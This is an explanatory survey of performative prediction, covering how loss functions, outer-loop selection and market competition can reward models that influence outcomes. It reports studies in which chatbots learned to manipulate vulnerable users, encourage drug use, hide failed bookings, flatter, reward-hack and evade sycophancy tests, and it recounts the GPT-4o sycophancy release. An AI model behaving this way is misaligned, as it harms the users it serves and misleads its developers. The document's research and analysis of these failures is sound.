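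Both papers treat the performative optimum as the goal. That makes sense for a shop, which should consider how customers respond to its prices. But a forecaster following the same calculation would report 100% for an event that will then happen 80% of the time. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that developers also have to weigh a model's effects on other people, which their theory does not cover.

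### Choosing a loss that keeps reports honest

If training rewards influence, developers might look for a loss function under which the honest report still does best. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees this. For any such rule and any point strictly between 0 and 1, there is an influence map with a slope below 1 whose only fixed point is that point, but under which some other report has a lower expected loss.

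They also show how large the error can be. With squared error, the accuracy and influence terms cancel at a best report between 0 and 1, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

The error equals the slope of the influence map times the report's distance from one half, so it is at most half the slope, or 25 percentage points when the slope is 0.5.

For other scoring rules, the error is the slope times a ratio. The numerator is how much lower the loss is when the event happens than when it doesn't. The denominator is how fast that difference grows as the report rises, which also determines how heavily the rule penalizes small misreports. With two outcomes, a developer who knows a limit on the slope can use an exponential rule to make the ratio as small as they like. If the difference is e^(Kp), it grows at a rate of Ke^(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K for every report. With K = 50, the best report in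 the main example is 0.62, and that report makes the true probability 0.61.

However, this rule rewards accuracy far more for some forecasts than for others. With K = 50, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained this way might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

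The rule still favours some fixed points over others. In the bank run example, the exponential rule above would favour a forecast close to 90%, and its mirror image would favour one close to 10%. A developer would have to know in advance which forecast was better for the bank.

This partial solution fails when there are three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only a limit on the strength of the influence, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the influence's strength.

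To see how large the errors might be in typical cases, they generated 1,000 random linear influence maps with five outcomes and calculated the best report for each under the equivalent of squared error. They stopped 52 calculations that took too long. In the other 948, the average distance from the report was 0.100 to the true probabilities and 0.152 to the fixed point. These distances combine the errors for all five outcomes. A distance of 0.10 could mean that the report is about 7 percentage points too high for one outcome and 7 too low for another.

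These simulations show how far a perfect optimizer would depart from honesty. No model learned anything in them, and real training could produce a much smaller departure.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Training can reward a chatbot's replies for their effects in the same way, even though the replies are not usually forecasts. Suppose developers reinforce replies that get a thumbs up. The chatbot can get one by being helpful, or by changing what the user believes or does before they rate the reply.

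Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and set up four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
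| A therapy user wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | No mention of the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure about a risky activity, such as gambling | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

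In each round, the model held new conversations with a second language model, which played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model to reply more as it had in the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and less as it had in the worst-rated sixteenth. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

Each update treats the chosen examples as fixed data, as retraining does. The model's influence on users still affects training, because users rated each reply after reacting to it and the researchers used those ratings to choose the examples. The conversations about risky activities are closest to performative prediction, since the reply changes what the user does, which changes the later ratings. Williams and colleagues say this part of the setup is unrealistic, because they made the harmful choice lead to a good experience. In the booking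 conversations, the model mostly misleads the person giving the rating.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found similar changes in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

They then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable to manipulation. The vulnerable users rewarded support for their harmful habits, while the others rewarded good advice. The model could read short notes about each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when vulnerable users were 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harm in their conversations while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

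The attempted remedies worked only partly. Harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell only slightly, even when ordinary safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about the booking and start talking users out of making one.

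The experiment shows what training can produce if users' ratings reward manipulation, but not how often real users' ratings do so. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce these effects, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes tasks.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) provides more recent evidence from a commercial chatbot. The chatbot's developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue a conversation. Although the predictions correlated well with their usual measure of quality, the developers judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs up as they said goodbye, for example, so the predictions favoured flattery. Users also tended to skip the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, so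 the predictions favoured long answers over questions. The developers now use the predictions only as extra scores when they rank candidate replies.

These biases may not be cases of influence. Someone who is about to leave satisfied might give a thumbs up whatever the chatbot says last, so the flattery would only coincide with the good rating. Training would still reinforce the flattery, which means a chatbot can learn to flatter people from their ratings even if the flattery has no effect on them.

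### A learned habit or a calculation

The reward explains why the model in the therapy experiment learned to encourage some users' harmful habits, but it doesn't show whether the trained model works out how each user will react or has only learned which kind of reply goes with which kind of user.

Williams and colleagues looked for evidence in the model's written reasoning. They took a model trained with 10% manipulable users and told it to write down its goals, and its reasons for them, before replying. They then showed it the same user twice, changing only the notes about his character. The user had been off methamphetamine for three days and wanted to know whether a small dose would help him get through the week at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that it had to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, and told him to take the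 drug. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it wrote about the danger of relapse and advised him not to take the drug.

Although the first answer looks like a plan to influence the user, the instructions had pressed the model to keep asking why it wanted each goal. It was therefore likely to write down motives whether or not those motives had produced the reply. In most cases, the model justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading facts about the user. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They note that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and draw no firm conclusion about whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

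Another of their tests shows that the model needed to know very little about people. They replaced the notes about gullibility with hints about each user's favourite colour, red for the manipulable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. Liking red is no indication of how someone will respond to bad advice, so the simplest explanation is that the model learned to link red with one kind of reply. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" had slowed learning in the earlier version by making the model more careful.

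In a third version, both groups of users began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of conversations with the others. It could have distinguished the groups by predicting how each person would react, or by picking up on phrases that had accompanied good ratings.

The same ambiguity arises in the main example. Suppose we train two models with policy gradients until both report 1. One has learned to answer 1 to questions of this kind, while the other estimates the influence map and calculates which report has the lowest loss. As long as the map stays the same, their reports and expected losses are identical, so we can't tell them apart from the training record. If developers used the two-stage method instead, they made the calculation themselves, and the finished model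 may contain only the result.

If the map changed to f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and both models were told before their next forecast, the model that calculates would switch to reporting 0, with an expected loss of 0.20, while the model with the habit would still report 1, with an expected loss of 0.30.

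## Selection among training runs

Developers usually train several versions of a model, compare them and keep the one with the best results. This comparison can favor a model that influences outcomes, even if none of its training updates rewarded that influence. Researchers call the training of a single model the inner loop, and the process of comparing trained models and choosing which to keep or copy the outer loop.

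Suppose a developer trains three forecasters with ordinary updates, which treat each recorded outcome as fixed. By chance, they end up reporting 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Each publishes its forecasts in a different town, and in every town the event follows the map from the main example, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. (As before, calculations on small examples are this reference's own.)

| Report | Event rate in its own town | Expected loss in its own town | Expected loss on events that happen 60% of the time regardless |
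|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

If the developer keeps the forecaster with the lowest loss in its own town, it will keep the one that reports 0.7, even though the event happens only 65% of the time there. Compared with a report of 0.6, the poorer match adds 0.01 to the loss and the higher event rate subtracts 0.02, but the developer measures only the total. Perdomo and colleagues use the term "performative risk" for a model's loss on the data that its own predictions bring about. An outer loop that scores each model on its own results selects for low performative risk.

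If the developer releases the chosen model without further training, it keeps reporting 0.7. If training continues, each refit moves the report back towards 0.6 and halves its advantage over the honest forecast. Selection therefore has the most effect when the outer loop selects often and the inner loop changes the model slowly. If the outer loop also selects the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, it may favour a rate near zero, because a forecaster that hardly updates keeps its report of 0.7 and its low loss.

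An outer loop can only select a report that some run already makes, so the highest report it can select depends on the number of runs. If reports scatter around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of 10 is about 0.68 on average, the highest of 100 about 0.73 and the highest of 1,000 about 0.76. A process that copies the selected run, varies the copies and selects again can produce even higher reports.

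Random variation in the loss slows this selection. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 changes the expected loss by only 0.01, and a developer would need about 1,840 outcomes per run before that difference was twice its standard error. With fewer outcomes, chance often determines which run is selected. Chance can also favor an overconfident forecaster when forecasts have no influence on outcomes. If an event happens 60% of the time whatever anyone forecasts, and the developer scores both forecasters on the same ten events, the one reporting 0.7 gets the lower loss about 38% of the time.

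### A learner that stores only two numbers

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether adding an outer loop can produce this kind of exploitation when the inner loop does not. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They call an incentive hidden if a learner could improve its results by acting on it but does not learn to.

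Their main outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of inner-loop steps, called the interval, it does three things:

1. It measures the performance of every learner.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including both their learned parameters and their training settings.
3. It randomly changes the training settings of all the learners, but leaves their parameters alone.

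In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the honest prediction for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first is exactly zero if the learner's previous prediction for the second was above 0.5, and otherwise has a variance of σ².

Predicting just above 0.5 for the second number raises its expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25, but removes σ² from the error on the first number at the next step. If σ² is 1, a learner that keeps doing this has a total error of about 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for an honest learner. Ordinary updates do not account for this benefit, because each one only moves the second prediction towards the latest value of the second number.

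This learner has no inputs and learns only its two predictions. It has nowhere to store the fact that a prediction above 0.5 makes the first number easier to predict, so it cannot represent its influence. If its second prediction settles above 0.5 only when there is an outer loop, the outer loop must be the cause.

The high predictions that the outer loop selects can arise by chance. For instance, if each update moves the second prediction a fifth of the way towards the latest number, the prediction fluctuates around zero and is above 0.5 about 7% of the time. Population-based training scores learners on the last step of each interval. A learner whose prediction was above 0.5 one step earlier is likely to have a low loss on that last step, so its parameters get copied.

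Learners trained without an outer loop almost never ended up exploiting the effect, but those trained with population-based training and a large population often did. Both groups had the same loss function and inner-loop updates.

### Cooperating with a future self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, a learner plays each round against its own previous move. The following losses are Krueger and colleagues' rewards with the sign reversed.

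| Previous move | Loss from defecting now | Loss from cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cooperated | −0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always lowers the current loss by 0.5 and raises the next round's loss by 1. The researchers trained each learner with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, and set it to count only the current round's loss. A learner trained this way should defect, so cooperation counts as a failure. Cooperation here stands for any action that changes the environment now to get better results later.

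The learner again stores a single number, which sets its probability of defecting. If it cooperates with probability c in every round, its average loss is 0.5 − 0.5c. The inner loop pushes c down because cooperating raises the immediate loss, while an outer loop that compares learners' losses favours a high c.

Without an outer loop, the learners almost always learned to defect. With population-based training, many learned to cooperate, but only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough. The researchers, who tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, had expected both effects because a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

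Cooperation appeared even with an interval of one step, although the benefit of cooperating arrives a round later, after the outer loop has already acted. This happens because a learner that usually cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it starts the current round in a better position.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The example has no inner loop, and after each round the outer loop copies the best agent over the worst.

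| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Change after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, 0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | None: one defector replaces another |
| 3 | Defects, 0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | None: one cooperator replaces another |
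| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

They describe the first two rounds and then state that the cycle repeats. Applying the same copying rule for three more rounds supports their point more strongly, because defection dies out when a defector does well for one round and then faces its own previous move.

The example explains how cooperation survives, but not how it starts. A lone cooperator among defectors would have a loss of 1 in its first round, compared with 0.5 for the others, and the outer loop would replace it immediately. In the test, the learners began with random policies that cooperated about half the time on average, so the outer loop had cooperators to preserve from the start.

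### Two controls

The researchers suspected that population-based training encouraged cooperation both by evaluating learners over a longer period than the inner loop did and by responding to the correlation between a learner's policy and its previous move. They ran a control for each possibility.

A test of the longer period used REINFORCE as the outer loop instead of population-based training. REINFORCE adjusted the learners' parameters to reduce their total loss over the interval. Learners again cooperated, but only when the interval was longer than one step. An outer loop that counts later losses can therefore have the same effect without copying the best learners.

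The other control, a Q-learning system, had no outer loop. It usually chose the move with the lower estimated loss in the current round, but sometimes picked at random. If its previous moves had been evenly mixed, the estimated loss would have been 0 for defecting and 0.5 for cooperating, so it would have defected. But it tended to repeat its last move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, at a loss of 0, and mostly defected after defecting, at a loss of 0.5. This can make cooperation look as good as defection.

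In 10 of 30 runs, the system went on cooperating most of the time, and its estimated losses for the two moves both stayed near 0.07. In the others it learned to defect, with estimated losses of about 0.45 for defecting and 0.92 for cooperating. The failures to learn to defect lasted even when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, they occurred only when the researchers gave the system one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and started it with "cooperate" as its previous move.

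This control limits what anyone can infer from a failed test. A learner can end up changing its environment at some loss to itself because of how it averages its own experience, even without selection between learners.

### Recommending articles to users who change

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulation of a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. The top article then makes users of that type more or less likely to return, depending on how much it interests them, and always increases their interest in its topic.

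The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article each user would click. The researchers trained 20 of these in parallel, each with its own copy of the users, and repeated the experiment 20 times with and without population-based training. The outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps but did not change their training settings.

With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. In both conditions, the service typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

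A more accurate recommender might change users faster because it is better at showing them what they like, so the researchers compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop caused less change than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of changes in their users.

This is weaker evidence than the two simpler tests provide. The researchers built the changes in users into the simulation, so it can show only that an outer loop increases them. They report that the pattern holds when the user types start out about equally common and the mix of users changes faster than individual interests. The outer loop also copied a recommender without its users, so a copy did not inherit the audience that had helped the original score well.

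### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run one copy of the environment per learner and rotate the learners through the copies. Each learner makes one decision, receives the result and moves to the next copy. If there are more copies than steps between comparisons, the outer loop compares results before any learner returns to a copy it has changed.

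In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner then loses reward by cooperating, while the next learner to arrive gets the benefit and becomes more likely to be copied. Context swapping brought exploitation close to its normal level in both of the simpler tests. It also stopped the Q-learning system from settling on cooperation, although that system had no outer loop. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, however, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

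Moving recommenders between copies of the user population did not work in the news simulation. It made no clear difference to how fast or how far users changed when population-based training was used, and it mainly slowed learning when population-based training was not used. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies diverge. A recommender that moves to a new copy meets users with different interests, so the articles that were best for the previous group may be wrong for the new one.

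Context swapping also depends on a delay between a prediction and its effect. The main example has no such delay, because a report of 0.7 raises the chance of the same event that the developer uses to score it, so moving the forecaster to another town afterwards would not remove its advantage. Decoupled approval would, because the developer would publish one forecast everywhere and score all three forecasters on the same outcomes.

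### Choosing settings and checkpoints

A hyperparameter search is a common outer loop. Developers train separate models with different settings, such as learning rates, and keep the settings that give the lowest loss on a validation set, data held back for comparisons. Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training has more control than most such methods because it repeatedly copies learned parameters directly during training. An ordinary search can encourage influence only through the settings it chooses.

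Population-based training was uncommon in language-model development until recently. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied it to models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train eight learners in parallel on puzzles, mathematics, programming and tasks that involved using software, and regularly measured each learner's validation score. If a learner was in the bottom quarter and more than a set margin behind the best, the system changed its settings. If it was further behind, the system replaced it with a copy of a stronger learner. On all four benchmarks, the population did better on average than eight independent runs with the same computing budget.

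In these tasks, automatic checks decide whether an answer is correct. A model's answer to a puzzle cannot change the solution or make the next puzzle easier, so selection cannot reward performative influence. The same outer loop could reward it if developers replaced the validation test with the behaviour of real users.

Xu and colleagues chose strict replacement rules partly because small validation sets give noisy scores, and their set for puzzles had only 229 items. Such rules would also slow selection for a small influence like the one in the main example, where 0.7 has an advantage of only 0.01 over 0.6.

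Developers also choose among checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in training. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a recent case from a commercial coding assistant. The developers saved a checkpoint every 100 training steps and tested each one on 19 examples. When a checkpoint did well, they sometimes tested nearby checkpoints too, perhaps at every tenth step. They then tried the most promising candidates on real users.

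The first stage uses fixed examples, so a checkpoint can't improve its result by changing them. In the second stage, the suggestions can change what users do next. A checkpoint's influence on users can therefore affect selection at the last stage, even if it affected no earlier comparison.

### When a live test and a benchmark disagree

An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but each version can then change its users' behaviour. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) analyses how this affects comparisons between language models.

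In Li's example, 100 users of each model first ask for help with a routine email. Both models give an unusable answer 10% of the time. On difficult emails, the old model fails 70% of the time and the new one 30%, so the new model is at least as good on both kinds of task. The new model also gives excellent answers to routine requests more often, and users who receive an excellent answer come back with a difficult request.

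In the second round, the old model therefore gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and it fails on 16.7% of them. The new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult requests and fails on 27.8%. Averaged over the two rounds, the failure rate is 13.3% for the old model and 18.9% for the new one. A developer who kept the model with fewer failures in the live test would keep the worse one.

More users would not solve this problem. Li proves that a benchmark and an A/B test converge to different quantities as the amount of data grows. A benchmark evaluates all models on the same requests, while an A/B test evaluates each model on the requests it leads users to make. The two quantities differ by a term for the change in requests, similar to the influence term in the loss.

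If the models differ enough on the same requests, compared with how much the requests change, both methods must rank the models the same way. Li suggests that developers estimate these quantities from past data before deciding whether they need a live test. The analysis also shows that feedback between users and models can make the results of long conversations vary much more, so a count of independent outcomes, like the 1,840 above, may be too low for conversations.

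The email example is invented, but it shows that selection can reward influence that no one would call manipulation. The old model discourages users from asking it hard questions, which lowers its failure rate.

### Selecting chatbots by how users respond

*CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta developed social chatbots using an inner loop based on single replies and an outer loop based on a week of user behaviour. In the reinforcement learning stage, the developers gave the model a fixed conversation history and trained only its next reply. They then tested new versions on randomly chosen users for seven days and measured how many used the chatbot and how much they used it.

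Of eight versions released after the public launch, seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the chatbot and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with it. The developers also used A/B tests to choose training methods and switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it produced more engagement.

A model could raise engagement in such a test by being better company or by making people more dependent on it, and engagement figures alone cannot distinguish the two. The tests also exposed a failure in the inner loop. The model Meta used to predict preferences gave Version 12 unusually high scores on user conversations, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in the live test. Selection on real outcomes may reward a model that changes its users, but it can also remove one that exploits a flawed training score.

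The outer loop can work without changing a model's parameters. *SAGE* (2026) describes a live system that automatically writes new instructions for a language model and tests up to three candidates against the current version for about 48 hours. The candidate that most increases the share of users who return the next day becomes the new version. Candidates must first pass a clinical review and tests for safety and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement).

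Users stay with one version during a test, and the system reassigns them for the next. As in context swapping, a version therefore does not keep an audience that it has changed over several rounds. But the test measures next-day return, and 48 hours is long enough for a set of instructions to affect that. The tests for sycophancy are therefore the main protection against a version raising its return rate through sycophancy.

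*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used a live experiment to measure which of three chatbot versions developers would have chosen if they had selected for user approval. Each version was tested on at least a million prompts. The versions differed in how much weight their training gave to a prediction of whether users would add a "Love" reaction. Compared with no weight, moderate weight increased Love reactions by 9.7% and heavy weight increased them by 28%. With heavy weight, the researchers also saw reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways its developers did not want.

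A developer who selected the version with the most Love reactions would have kept the one with visible reward hacking. The weights used in training created the differences between the versions, so the experiment does not show that selection alone produces the behaviour. A higher reaction rate also does not show that the replies changed users, since the model may just have learned what users already liked.

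### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version the next day. The episode involved a change in training and a separate decision about which model to release.

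The change in training came first. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. This part of the episode is an example of training that rewards replies for how users respond.

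OpenAI's release decision was a case of selection among training runs. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that engineers created many candidate versions with slightly different training. OpenAI picked the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tested them on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

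The team responsible for the model's tone thought HH was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. The company released the model because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI could have prevented the release at either step. Even with the same training, it could have listened to its testers and kept HH back. A different reward might also have made the candidates less sycophantic, which would have left less flattery for the same A/B test to select. The company had no measure of sycophancy for comparing HH with the rejected candidates, so it is difficult to say which step contributed more.

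It is also unclear how much of HH's success came from influencing users, since they may already have liked flattery. The daily return rate comes closer to measuring a performative effect, since a reply one day may affect what someone does the next, but people also return to a chatbot because it is useful. The episode is therefore good evidence that selection by user response can favour sycophancy, but weaker evidence that it favoured influencing users.

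The version that OpenAI restored also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, including the March update that replaced HH. The sycophancy had therefore started before the April decision.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Both changes add information that user approval does not provide. In its first account, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period might expose flattery that people enjoy briefly and later regret, but it gives a model more time to change what satisfies its users. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, the REINFORCE outer loop produced cooperation only when it counted more than one step.

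### Competition between companies

A market can act as an outer loop without anyone running it. Customers move to the products they prefer, successful companies have more money to train new models, and competitors copy what works. If a model attracts customers partly by changing what they want, competition can spread that behaviour even if no company intended it.

In the main example, whether the less honest forecaster appears more accurate depends on whether competitors face the same outcomes. If two newspapers in separate towns report 0.6 and 0.7, their expected losses are 0.24 and 0.23, so the less honest one appears more accurate. If they instead forecast the same event and the public responds to the average of their reports, the event happens 62.5% of the time. The newspaper reporting 0.6 then has an expected loss of 0.235 and the other 0.24, so the one closer to the truth appears more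 accurate. The exaggerated forecast still makes the event more likely, but that also lowers the competitor's expected loss. Companies that each influence mainly their own users are more like newspapers in separate towns.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that optimizing language models to compete for an audience, in settings such as advertising, elections and social media, can make them misaligned even when they are instructed to remain truthful. Because researchers optimized the models for an audience's approval, the experiments provide evidence about the pressure on each company, but only indirect evidence about what a market would select over time.

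OpenAI's later decisions show how competition can affect the measures a company uses. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which was less likely to validate delusional thinking, and some users complained that the model was colder. According to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

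## A model that represents and pursues its influence

A policy gradient or an outer loop can produce a forecaster that reports 1 in the main example, even if nothing inside the forecaster works out why 1 does so well. The last of the four routes runs through the finished model itself. The model carries information about how its reports change outcomes, and it chooses its reports for the sake of those changes. To do this, it has to meet four requirements:

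1. It represents the fact that its output affects the outcome.
2. It estimates the influence map, so it has some idea of what would follow each report.
3. It compares possible outputs by their results.
4. It has an aim that ranks those results.

A model that meets only the first two represents its influence but does not pursue it. Suppose such a model knows that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. It might start with a guess of 0.5, work out that publishing 0.5 would make the event 55% likely, revise its guess to 0.55, then to 0.575, and finally settle on 0.6. It reports 0.6 honestly, and at no point does it ask whether one outcome would be better than another. (The calculations on small examples are again this reference's own.)

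A model that meets all four requirements, with low loss as its aim, compares the expected losses of the possible reports and chooses 1.

The model's report depends on its aim. If it aims for the smallest gap between its report and the true probability, it meets all four requirements and still reports 0.6. If it aims to prevent the event, it reports 0, which lowers the probability to 30%. If it aims to cause the event, it reports 1, as the model that aims for low loss does, but for a reason unrelated to loss.

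A model that aims for low loss needs a precise estimate of the influence map to choose the best report. If it believes the slope is 0.4 when it is actually 0.5, it calculates that its best report is 0.5. The event then happens 55% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.25, slightly worse than for the honest report. If it believes the slope is 0.45, it reports 0.75. A model with only a rough idea of its influence might therefore distort its forecasts a little, or gain nothing by distorting them.

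### Where the idea comes from

Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a short story about people building a machine to answer questions about the future. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true if the machine announced it, so the machine would have to choose between them somehow. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what it should have said, so the machine has no strategy and might cycle through predictions without ever finding a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing events that nobody else expected. Demski did not mean any of the characters to be entirely right.

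The story doesn't explain how a trained machine could develop its own strategy. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had described one way earlier that year in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call the training algorithm, usually gradient descent, the base optimizer. Sometimes the trained model itself searches through options for one that does well by some internal standard. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix they use as the opposite of "meta".

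In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger distinguishes two problems. The outer alignment problem is to make the loss function match what people want. The inner alignment problem is to make the model's own objective match the loss function. A mesa-optimizer trained on squared error might aim for low squared error, or for something else that coincided with it during training. We therefore can't tell from the loss function what aim, if any, the model has.

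*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and others, argues that AI systems that only make predictions could be very useful and might be easier to align than general agents, but it treats self-fulfilling prophecies as a serious difficulty. Hudson cites it for the worst case, which is that a dead human is more predictable than a live one.

Hudson also lists four ways in which a model could come to optimize its predictions for their effects, even though nobody trains it by running a gradient through those effects:

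- The model searches for the prediction with the best expected score, because developers designed it to or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent selects between models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
- The model learns only from historical data but generalizes to a setting where it can influence outcomes.
- Developers produce powerful models by a process that doesn't use gradient updates.

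### Could historical data produce such a model?

Generalization from historical data is the most surprising of these, because the model never had any influence during training. The argument for it has five steps, and some are much stronger than others.

The argument's first premise, that a model learns from historical records that forecasts can change events, is very plausible. Newspapers and economics textbooks describe bank runs, opinion polls and inflation forecasts, and a model that predicts such text well has to learn how people respond to predictions.

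The model must then apply this knowledge to its own outputs. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a reply to Demski's story, John_Maxwell (2019) doubted that it would. The model's picture of the world might include a machine that makes predictions, but the model would have to learn about that machine by observation, much as people learn about brains. In the comments, Hubinger replied that machine learning favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself making them. John_Maxwell answered that a model could have that machinery without recognizing it as itself.

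Neither of them had experiments to settle the question. This step is easier for today's chatbots than for the hypothetical machine discussed in 2019, because developers usually tell a chatbot that it is an AI system and that a user will read its answer.

A model may make self-fulfilling prophecies without recognizing itself. A follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, considers a system that has only a rough, outside view of itself, and argues that a belief in "superpredictors" could lead it to make such prophecies. A reader of the first post gave an example. Suppose the system believes that the metal box on your desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. You ask it whether your digital records will survive for a century. The answer depends on how well you look after them, which depends on what the box tells you.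 The system works out what a paperclip-maximizing box would say, and gives that as its forecast. But the system is the box, so its mistaken belief about the box comes true, and it acts like a paperclip maximizer without having any aim of its own.

The third step is that the model answers questions by searching through possible answers and comparing them. Training on old records doesn't require this, since a model can get a low loss by going straight from a question to an answer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* addresses two main questions, one of which is when learned algorithms become optimizers. Many recent language models write out and compare several possible answers before replying, which makes this step more plausible than it was in 2019.

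The fourth step is the weakest. It requires the model to compare answers by a standard that counts the effects of giving each one. Suppose an event in the records had a 60% chance of happening whatever anyone forecast. A model that takes this probability as given picks 0.6, because that report has the lowest expected loss. A model that also counts its own influence picks 0.6 too, because it has no influence over this event. The two models have identical losses on every such record. They differ only when someone publishes their forecasts of events that those forecasts can affect. In the main example, the first model then reports 0.6 and the second reports 1.

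Finally, the model must keep the same procedure after release. If it does, and all the earlier steps hold, a model that has never influenced anything will start to exploit its influence as soon as it has some.

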